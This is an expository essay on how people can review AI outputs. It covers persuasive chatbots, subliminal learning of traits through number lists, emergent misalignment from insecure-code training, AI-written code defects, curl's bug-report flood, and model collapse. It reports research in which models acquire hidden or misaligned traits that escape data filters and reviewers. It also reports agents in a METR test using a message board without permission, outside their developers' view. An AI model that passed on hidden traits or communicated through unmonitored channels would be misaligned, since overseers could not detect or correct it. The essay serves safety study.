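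Drexler expected people to use AI for large-scale deception, and thought that effective countermeasures would also need AI systems that could influence large audiences. The conspiracy dialogues are an early example of such a countermeasure. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In these experiments, a chatbot could counter such theories soon after the event, when even investigators knew little.

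### Reviewing one transcript and reviewing thousands

A reviewer with a single transcript can look for false claims. If each claim took five minutes to check by hand, the 37 claims in one of the 2026 conversations would take about three hours. Automated checking is much faster, and the 2025 experiments suggest that it is fairly reliable.

People in these conversations can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. They also felt that they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A company that relied on user complaints to find errors would therefore miss most of them.

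Omitted facts are harder to find than false ones, because the transcript does not contain them. For example, an adviser could describe a pension plan in ten true sentences and leave out the fee for withdrawing money early. A fact-checker would approve every sentence, and would notice the omission only if they already knew about the fee or compared the answer with a list of what any fair answer should include.

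A consistent slant may not be visible in any one conversation. Suppose a chatbot begins each answer about an election with a true fact that favours one of two candidates. A neutral chatbot would favour each candidate half the time, while a slanted one might favour the first candidate 55% of the time. Every answer could pass review on its own, and a reviewer would need about 780 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant at the usual 5% significance level. The slant's influence could add up across millions of users long before a reviewer had checked that many.

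Refusals can form a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive models could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A chatbot that declines to argue for a tax cut might seem cautious unless a reviewer also sees that it readily argues for a tax rise.

Even a large collection of transcripts can fail to show effects on particular groups. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the policy and 3.7 points among those who agreed more. The researchers could see this difference because they had measured everyone's opinion beforehand. If a chatbot moved younger people 4 points towards a policy and an equal number of older people 4 points away from it, the average effect would be zero, and a study that reported only the average would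 miss both shifts.

To measure such effects, researchers need to know what people believed before and after the conversation, and they need a control group. In everyday use, people choose whether to ask a chatbot about politics, so those who do may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

Outside reviewers also need access to the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts from the 2026 experiments but withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute. The transcripts often contain personal data, and the institute is also concerned that someone could train more persuasive models on conversations labelled with how much they changed people's minds. The 2025 team used 56,283 earlier conversations in a similar way, to train the model that chose between replies.

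## AI output that trains new AI systems

Conversations, code and other AI output can become training data for another AI system, as earlier conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens on a larger scale. Developers use AI to generate whole collections of training text and refine models on the models' own outputs. They also train on web pages, which contain more and more AI-written text, so one model can learn from another without anyone planning it.

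### Building an AI system as a bounded task

Drexler argues that building an AI system can itself be a bounded task. In section 8.6 of his report, he writes that designing and optimizing a system for a given task, on given machines and in an acceptably short time, "does not entail open-ended, world-affecting activity". He says the same of designing the systems that do the designing, and so on.

In Section 10, Drexler describes how such tasks could add up to automated AI research. Researchers develop general components and training methods. Application developers combine these, train the result with data and performance measures chosen for the task, and revise it based on the results. AI tools gradually take over more of the work, while people move from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging performance. No single system improves itself. Drexler thinks many loosely connected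 tasks would be enough, and that they could raise progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound".

Even on Drexler's account, a series of bounded jobs can have an unbounded result. His claim in section 8.6, which is about what the builder does, seems right. A training job can run for ten hours on a fixed set of machines and access nothing else. But if the job produces a customer-service model, that model can hold conversations, which the training program cannot. If the company then connects it to customers' accounts, it can reach data that the training job could not. It may talk to a million people over three years, because the ten-hour limit applied only to its training.

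Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a real chatbot whose training objectives include forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations as long as possible. Limits on training time and hardware do not shorten those conversations.

In Drexler's model, the product also has a bounded task, and developers can test how well it performs. But training can give an AI system traits that have little to do with its task, and its developers may not think to test for them.

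### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a striking case in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. One model, the student, acquired a trait from the output of another, the teacher, although the output seemed unrelated to the trait. The main experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers gave the teacher a favourite animal, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset) or through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "You love owls".
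2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. A filter removed answers that were not properly formatted numbers, which was 23 to 38% of them. The researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on these lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

Students of the teacher that preferred owls named owls more often than a control student, which learned from lists the same model had written without that preference. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through code and written reasoning, and that both animal preferences and misalignment could pass to a student.

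OpenAI has since withdrawn the fine-tuning service behind the original paper's main experiments. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download and confirmed the general finding. They also tested preferences for politicians. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump mentioned him in about 78%. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

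However, the effect varies by animal and model. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the corresponding teachers' numbers, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Training on the animal-loving teachers' numbers also made Qwen give more invalid answers to the animal question. About half of those students' answers were valid, compared with about 99% of the control student's.

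A love of owls presumably shifts the numbers the teacher generates slightly. A student could reproduce the shift by learning the numbers directly, but if it is a copy of the same model, acquiring the love of owls would have a similar effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students sometimes acquire the preference instead. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is why the two models need to start with the same weights, the values in a neural network that training adjusts. If they started with different weights, the same preference would shift the numbers they generate in different ways.

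### The theorem on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Before the student has learned anything, the gap between the teacher's output and its own is roughly J × d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the square of this gap, its weights change by:

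δ = η × Jᵀ × J × d

Here η is the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together, weight by weight, and add up the results:

d · δ = η × |J × d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs for that input. If the teacher gained its trait by taking a small step to improve some score, then to a first approximation the student's step will also improve that score or leave it unchanged.

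For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its next number changes by 1 per unit of the first weight and 0.5 per unit of the second. The teacher's weights have changed by 0.2 and 0.4, so its output differs from the student's by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. With η = 0.1, training changes the student's weights by 0.04 and 0.02. If the second weight also controls the model's preference for owls, the student has moved 5% of the way to the teacher's preference by training only on numbers. In a larger model, some weights can move away from the teacher's, because the theorem covers only the overall direction.

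If the student and teacher start from different weights, that difference accounts for most of the gap. The student's J also differs from the teacher's, so the result is not guaranteed to be positive.

A simpler experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the theorem. A teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits while also producing some extra outputs that nobody trained. The student then learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It recognised digits far better than chance, although it had never seen a digit or a label during training.

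The theorem covers only the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment in the digit experiment and found it stayed weakly positive throughout training. They also tested a proposed remedy, which weakened the alignment but did not stop the student from acquiring the trait.

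Shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many student models on number lists under different settings. They counted a run as a clear success if the student named the target animal more often than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median increase among these |
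|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |

Pythia and OLMo are families of small language models. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student model worse at predicting ordinary text.

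Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies the probability of every possible next word. They found no consistent advantage for shared weights with this method. However, the teacher's probabilities can include the word "bear" even when the text never mentions an animal, and most of the transfer disappeared when the researchers removed animal names from a version of the training signal. This result is therefore weaker evidence for transfer through unrelated data.

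### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an unstable side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it is not confined to LoRA.

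The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, using its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one setting, the fine-tuned model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

A preference can still persist through a long chain of models. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first copy generated, another on that model's numbers, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such chains. The first teachers named owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model named owls in none of its 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of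 the three chains for having more of their first teachers' output pass the filter.

The tenth-generation models still had the preference for owls, although they never named owls in 180 answers under an empty system prompt. The researchers found that the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction that the owl-loving teachers had moved. When they added this difference to the original model, it named owls in 18.9% of its answers under the same empty prompt.

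### Insecure code and a general change in behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different problem, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such training led models to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. To exclude gibberish, an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

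The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. In a control that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the flaws themselves.

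*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the rate was about 50% on the newer GPT-4.1, and that the effect also appeared in an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights. But Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast with the control in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational control did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied between questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

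A leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they first train on. Someone who quietly hands over insecure code resembles a villain more than a helpful assistant, so training on such code makes the model act more like a villain in all contexts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such characters inside four open models. After harmful fine-tuning, patterns of activity linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger. Strengthening individual patterns produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers back close to normal. The researchers traced these patterns to stories about villains and domination in a large collection of web pages.

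Nadaf's experiments also support this explanation. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during the fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. However, blocking the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that misalignment also arises because the training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

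The invoice program that passes its tests by recognising the test cases would cause trouble mainly for the accounts department. But these results suggest that a coding model trained on thousands of similar programs might learn to cheat more generally. The experiments do not show that a few such programs among many legitimate ones would have this effect.

### Reading the data and testing the model

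A reviewer who read the owl-loving teacher's data would have seen only lists of numbers. Drexler suggests that developers can check for hidden information by training another network to extract it. van der Weijden and colleagues tried a simple version of this, training a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would have picked out the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

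A reviewer could detect even a difference this small over a whole dataset. If the 53% is not just noise, and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, about 1,400 lists from each source would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But the reviewer would need control lists from the same model, and would learn only that the two sets differed, which a harmless change to the teacher's instructions could also cause.

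Randomly rearranging the numbers is an alternative to detecting the signal, but it may not always prevent transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers across a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. But Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and these still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) reports strong transmission of two of five animal preferences through paraphrases of ordinary text, despite several filters for the animals.

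In the emergent misalignment experiments, a security expert could have found the flaws in the training data, but no example praised a dictator, as the trained model later did. A scanner that looked only at the code would not have distinguished the insecure dataset from the educational one, although they had very different effects on the original model.

Another check is to test the trained model, which examines what the training did. Asking the student for its favourite animal reveals a preference that no individual list contains. Asking the coding model about politics could reveal a change that a test of its coding would miss. But testers have to choose their questions, and the trait may appear in answers to questions they don't ask. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than it acquires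 the teacher's own trait. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, for instance, students whose teacher preferred wolves often chose wolverines.

Collecting more answers does not help much if the prompt fails to bring out the trait. If the 180 answers that Vo and colleagues collected under the empty prompt were independent, finding no owls would put the rate under that prompt below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. Yet the same models named owls in 21.1% of answers under their usual prompt. Developers could also inspect the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits from the change in a student model's weights, without access to the training data. Such methods could suggest what to test, though the internal measure that Vo and colleagues used required knowing the trait and having access to the teacher models.

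### How much of the building AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work. The company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the result. The share of work that Claude leads may also differ from its share of the progress, since choosing what to train may matter more than running many routine experiments.

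Drexler's separate stages offer protection here. The number experiment produces a teacher, a dataset and a student, and developers can test each before moving on. Testing the teacher would have exposed the owl preference, because the first teachers in Vo and colleagues' chains named owls in every answer. A team that keeps its datasets separate can also train a control student, which is how researchers discovered subliminal learning. If the weights stay fixed after testing, people use the same model that the testers examined, though it may still behave differently in new situations.

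Later stages still need testing even when each earlier stage has been tested. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences could pass on very different amounts of a preference, depending on how their own training documents had expressed it. Developers also have to choose the right version to release, which Anthropic now thinks it failed to do with Mythos 5.

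## Many small AI contributions to a shared system

Checking each part separately can also miss problems in a program that people and AI agents build through thousands of small changes. Each change may come from a bounded process and pass careful review while the program as a whole gets worse.

### What a review of one change leaves out

Suppose that each accepted change has a 0.2% chance of carrying a defect that its reviewers missed. Reviewers who work to this standard are right 499 times out of 500. After 5,000 changes:

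expected defects = 5,000 × 0.002 = 10

chance of at least one defect = 1 − 0.998^5,000, or more than 99.99%

The expected number is 10 even if defects tend to come in clusters, but the second figure assumes that they occur independently.

Two changes can also be correct separately and fail together. For example, one agent makes a payment system resend any payment that the bank has not confirmed within five seconds. Another agent adds a fraud check that delays each confirmation by six seconds. Together, these changes could make the system pay every bill twice.

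Among n changes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 changes. If one pair in a million causes a failure (an invented rate), the totals are:

| Changes | Expected defects in single changes | Pairs | Expected harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 499,500 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 12,497,500 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 49,995,000 | 50 |

Doubling the number of changes doubles the first kind of failure but quadruples the number of harmful pairs. At these rates, harmful pairs become the larger problem after about 4,000 changes, and checking each change more carefully in isolation would not reduce them.

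Most pairs of changes in a real program never affect each other, and good design helps prevent them from doing so. If developers divided the 5,000 changes equally among 50 parts that could not interfere with each other, only 247,500 pairs could interact, about 2% of the total. Tests of the whole program also help because they run all the accepted changes together, but they cover only the combinations that somebody thought to test.

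### AI-written code after people accept it

The 0.2% is invented, but errors of this kind seem to be about that common. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on 302,579 commits (recorded changes to a project) that AI tools had written in 6,299 public projects. About 0.55% of the commits, or 27 in every 5,000, introduced a correctness error, such as using a variable that does not exist. Of all the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. If correctness errors survived at the same rate, those from about six of the 27 commits would remain.

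These figures are rough. About 14% of the issues in a hand-checked sample were false alarms, and the checkers would not detect a program that runs without errors but does the wrong job.

Liu and colleagues found that issues more than nine months old were about as likely to survive as issues less than three months old (22.8% and 21.3%). This suggests developers either fix an issue fairly soon or leave it alone, though the older commits may come from different projects than the newer ones. The number of surviving issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026, as the use of AI tools spread.

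Most of the issues were code smells, meaning untidy code that is harder to maintain. The AI tools removed slightly more of these than they added (439,817 versus 432,748). But they added more correctness errors than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The study didn't compare AI commits with human ones, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, made that comparison by tracking every line added to 182 open-source projects over about a year. Developers changed AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but AI-written lines needed about 46% more corrective work, such as bug fixes. When a project's share of AI code was higher in one month, its rate of corrective work tended to be higher the next month, including work by human developers. Corrective work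 was also about 6% greater for each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review. That is only a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

Other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about how long AI code lasts, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from assistants that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. The results for Devin, an agent that works largely by itself, depended on the method. When the researchers treated each line as independent, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But a single reorganisation can rewrite a thousand lines, so those lines are not independent evidence. After the researchers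 allowed for this, only three comparisons showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels.

Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data. They again found no significant difference in overall maintenance, but the result for corrective work depended on how they decided which commits were fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement. Xia and Miller also used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases, but their classifier agreed closely with one author's labels on a sample of 100 commits. The extra corrective work is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

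Code can also last without being good. Version A of the invoice program could go unchanged for three years before its dates overflowed.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) found that a file's size and recent changes predicted whether developers would modify AI-written code better than the code's content did. If so, a reviewer who reads only the new lines lacks some of the most useful information for predicting whether they will be modified.

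Agents may also find it harder to build on each other's work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that agents usually solved fewer follow-up tasks when an agent had written the earlier code than when a person had, with drops of up to 13.1%. GPT-5 did slightly better with agent-written code on two benchmarks, but had a 12.5% drop on a third, which involved adding new features.

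One reason might be duplication. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) compared the new functions in 617 pull requests with existing functions in the same project. They scored each pull request by the similarity of its closest match in meaning, even if the code was worded differently. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote existing code. The comparison covers only one project. In a wider set of Python projects, comments on agents' pull requests expressed less anger and disgust than those on people's, so reviewers do not seem to have objected much to the duplication.

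A duplicate function can work perfectly, but if it contains a bug, developers have to repair every copy. If there are five copies and developers have a 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all five only 59% of the time.

### Too many useful reports

Bug reports are small contributions too, and they take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg's curl project began its main programme of rewards for security reports in April 2019. The programme paid more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg writes that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in more and more problems that AI tools had made up. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site covering free software, people stopped admitting to it after three or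 four reports. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team assessed each report, spending between half an hour and three hours each. If 3.5 people spent an hour each on a report, the team spent about 23 person-hours assessing reports for every confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and 70 when 5% were.

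Then the quality of the reports recovered, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg says that the confirmed rate was back to 15 or 16% and that the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. By May it was getting more than one a day, according to a post of his that Willison (2026) quotes. On the same assumptions, seven reports a week would take 24.5 person-hours. Stenberg had said that his colleagues might each have only three hours a week for curl, so six of them would have 18 hours in total. The reports would take all of that time and part of Stenberg's week, not counting any time spent on fixes.

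The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July and used some of the time to catch up on features and documentation. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg accepts that this also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that the project had asked to join. The team decided that five were minor vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The change suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described. Finding 41 real problems is a good result, but somebody still had to identify the one harmful suggestion.

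The same service had already found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The flaw appears only after a combination of steps, in which a server cuts off an upload in a particular way and the application then closes that upload before closing the larger group of transfers it belongs to. Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed, but the team still released the fix two weeks early.

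But he also complains that AI tools keep finding combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Thirty on/off options give more than a billion combinations. Most combinations that misbehave may do no harm in practice, but people have to spend time deciding which ones matter.

More than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend in a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific. Curl's experience was not typical at first, since several comparable projects saw no meaningful rise in reports during 2025. Curl had much less trouble with proposed code changes, because about 200 automated jobs check each one before a person needs to look at it. Without such filters, people may have too little time to consider how contributions fit together, as at the company He and colleagues studied, where the number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers. Rahman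 and colleagues found that people also made most of the later modifications to AI-written code, by every measure the study used.

### How short-lived agents can share a lasting record

A program's source code outlasts the agents that write it, and later agents read it before adding their own changes. Agents can also create a shared record themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), written for METR, describes a test in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. The agents ran in separate environments and did not have permission to use the board.

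A record of this kind can give a group of agents continuity that no single agent has. Suppose a task takes 40 hours of work, and each agent runs for one hour and then loses its memory. Without a record, every agent repeats the same first hour of work. But if each agent spends ten minutes reading its predecessors' notes and 50 minutes continuing their work, 48 agents in a row can finish the task in two days, with none exceeding its one-hour limit.

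Hospitals rely on the same principle when nurses change shifts and the incoming nurse uses the patient's chart to continue treatment. But a record also preserves mistakes. Suppose an early agent wrongly writes that a database's owner has approved deleting it. Later agents may act on the note without being able to check with the agent that wrote it. A reviewer who reads only the last agent's transcript will see it follow what looks like a reasonable instruction, and will need the record's history to find where the mistake began.

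This weakens one of the protections that Drexler proposes. Section 6.7 of his report argues that fixed functions cannot collude, because they cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes. A fixed function always gives the same output for the same input, but if its input includes a board that other services can write on, its output can change from one run to the next. The protection therefore also depends on who can change the input.

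Developers could wipe the record after each run, but they would lose anything useful in it. Drexler's section 16 describes a safer way to share experience, with a fleet of self-driving cars as the example. The cars send their experience to a central team, which trains an improved version of the software and tests it before any car receives it. If the team corrects a new fault as soon as one of N cars encounters it, each car has at most about a 1/N chance of being the one affected. This is slower than letting the cars rewrite one another's software, but it lets people check what the fleet has learned.

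Drexler expects "unintended, perverse interactions" among some sets of services to be routine (section 6.9), and does not claim that such measures would prevent every bad interaction. He expects researchers to become familiar with these interactions through experience. That seems reasonable for faults like the double payment, which people would notice quickly and could fix. It is less reassuring when agents communicate through a channel that their developers never meant them to use, because people may not be monitoring it.

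In section 14.8, Drexler leaves open what conditions would keep connected services from collectively behaving like an agent that nobody designed. He recommends studying both how to build stable, transparent systems and what dangerous agent-like behaviour would look like, since there is no sharp line between agents and other systems.

### Model collapse

The web is also a shared record, and developers train new language models on it. When each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the models can degrade, which is called model collapse. They mainly lose variety and accuracy, whereas subliminal learning can pass a particular trait to a student model.

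If 1% of the texts in a collection are in a rare dialect, and a model reproduces this share perfectly, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 of its texts contains none in the dialect. A model trained on that sample cannot learn the dialect, and neither can any later model trained only on its output. A reviewer could read all 100 texts and find nothing wrong.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Later generations became worse at predicting the original articles. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

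Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models could avoid collapse if developers added generated data to the old data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from its data, then produces a new batch of values scattered around that estimate. If each generation uses only the latest batch, the errors accumulate, and after k generations the expected squared error is k times that of the first. If every batch stays in the collection, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the data, so the expected squared error is this many times that of the first generation:

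1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large in the first case but only about 1.63 times as large in the second. The sum in the second case never exceeds 1.65.

Training on the web falls between these cases. Old text remains available and people keep writing, but developers choose which text to use and how much. Old human text also goes out of date, so developers who want to preserve variety still need new human writing and a way to tell it from model output.

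## What a review of outputs would have to establish

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an artifact still needs to know how much harm it could do if they have missed something. Five questions cover most of this:

1. What can it do?
2. How far can it spread?
3. How long will it stay in use?
4. Can anyone withdraw it?
5. Could the reviewer tell if something were wrong?

The first three correspond to the effect per copy-year, the number of copies and the number of years in the earlier expression for total effect. The fourth concerns ending the effect early, and the fifth concerns how much confidence a clean review justifies.

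### A scheduling program for a hospital

Suppose an AI system writes a program that schedules surgery at a hospital. Each evening the program reads the waiting list and the staff rota, ranks patients by urgency and by how long they have waited, and writes a timetable. Its one flaw is that it resets a patient's waiting time to zero when the hospital postpones their operation.

The program's job is only to write timetables, but if the IT department runs it under an administrator's account, a fault could also change medical records or send messages to patients. Even without that access, a timetable it writes can delay an operation that somebody needs.

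The hospital performs 20,000 operations a year and belongs to a group of 40 similar hospitals, any of which could copy the program and its flaw. The flaw could also spread if a developer trained the next scheduler on the program's timetables.

The hospital plans to use the program for two years but may keep it longer, because nobody has a strong reason to replace software that seems to work. Staff can switch it off in a minute if somebody still knows how to schedule by hand, but patients cannot get back the months they have already lost.

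A reviewer probably could not tell from a single timetable that anything was wrong. The timetable would have no double bookings, and the urgent cases would come first. The flaw would show up only if somebody followed postponed patients for several months, so the hospital should pay particular attention to the first four questions.

### What no checker can decide

The hospital might want a tool that reads any program and reports whether it will ever misbehave. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a fully general version. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

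No tool can always tell whether a scheduler will ever double-book an operating theatre. For any program P, one could write a scheduler that runs P and then, if P finishes, prints a double-booked timetable. This scheduler double-books exactly when P finishes, so a tool that could always predict double-booking could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

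Rice's theorem doesn't rule out analyzing any particular program. It also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states that a tool could in principle work through. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is little help in practice.

It is more useful to give up on handling every program and reject those the tool cannot settle, even if some are harmless. A commenter on John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* suggests a very simple test for whether a program will finish, which is that it contains no loops and no functions that call themselves. This is a property of the program's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Linux uses a more elaborate test for eBPF programs, which users load into its kernel. It rejects a program unless it can establish beforehand that the program will finish and use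 only the memory it is allowed.

Restricted languages make such tests easier. Another commenter points out that many websites have users write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless. But even in a language where the number of repetitions of each loop must be set before the loop starts, so that every program finishes, no general procedure can decide whether a program would produce a double booking for some input.

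The hospital could also require the supplier to send a proof that the scheduler never double-books. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the supplier does that, and the hospital only has to run a program that checks each step. However, the hospital must turn away good schedulers whose suppliers can't find a proof.

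An easier way to prevent double bookings is to have a short, separate program check each evening's timetable before anyone uses it. This program doesn't have to predict what the scheduler will do on other evenings. Neither this check nor the proof would catch the resetting of waiting times, because nobody wrote a rule against it.

### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose that reviewers instead test the scheduler on 300 bookings, chosen at random from those it will have to make, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

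(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, the chance is 4.9%, as with the 300 chips earlier. The trials therefore support a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

A failure rate of 1% would still mean 200 failures a year at one hospital, or 8,000 across all 40. The reviewers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a rate below one in 100,000.

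This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only 60%, as in the earlier example of code reviewers, the limit rises to about 1.7%. If they check bookings only for clashes, more trials will never reveal that the program has lost the record of how long somebody waited.

The trials also provide no evidence about conditions the reviewers did not sample. Suppose all 300 bookings came from ordinary weeks, but 5% of the hospital's bookings happen during epidemics, when it postpones many operations at once. The program might fail on every one of those epidemic bookings. The reviewers could then conclude only that the overall failure rate is below about 6%, which is 1% of the ordinary bookings plus all of the others.

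### Whether checking is easier than producing

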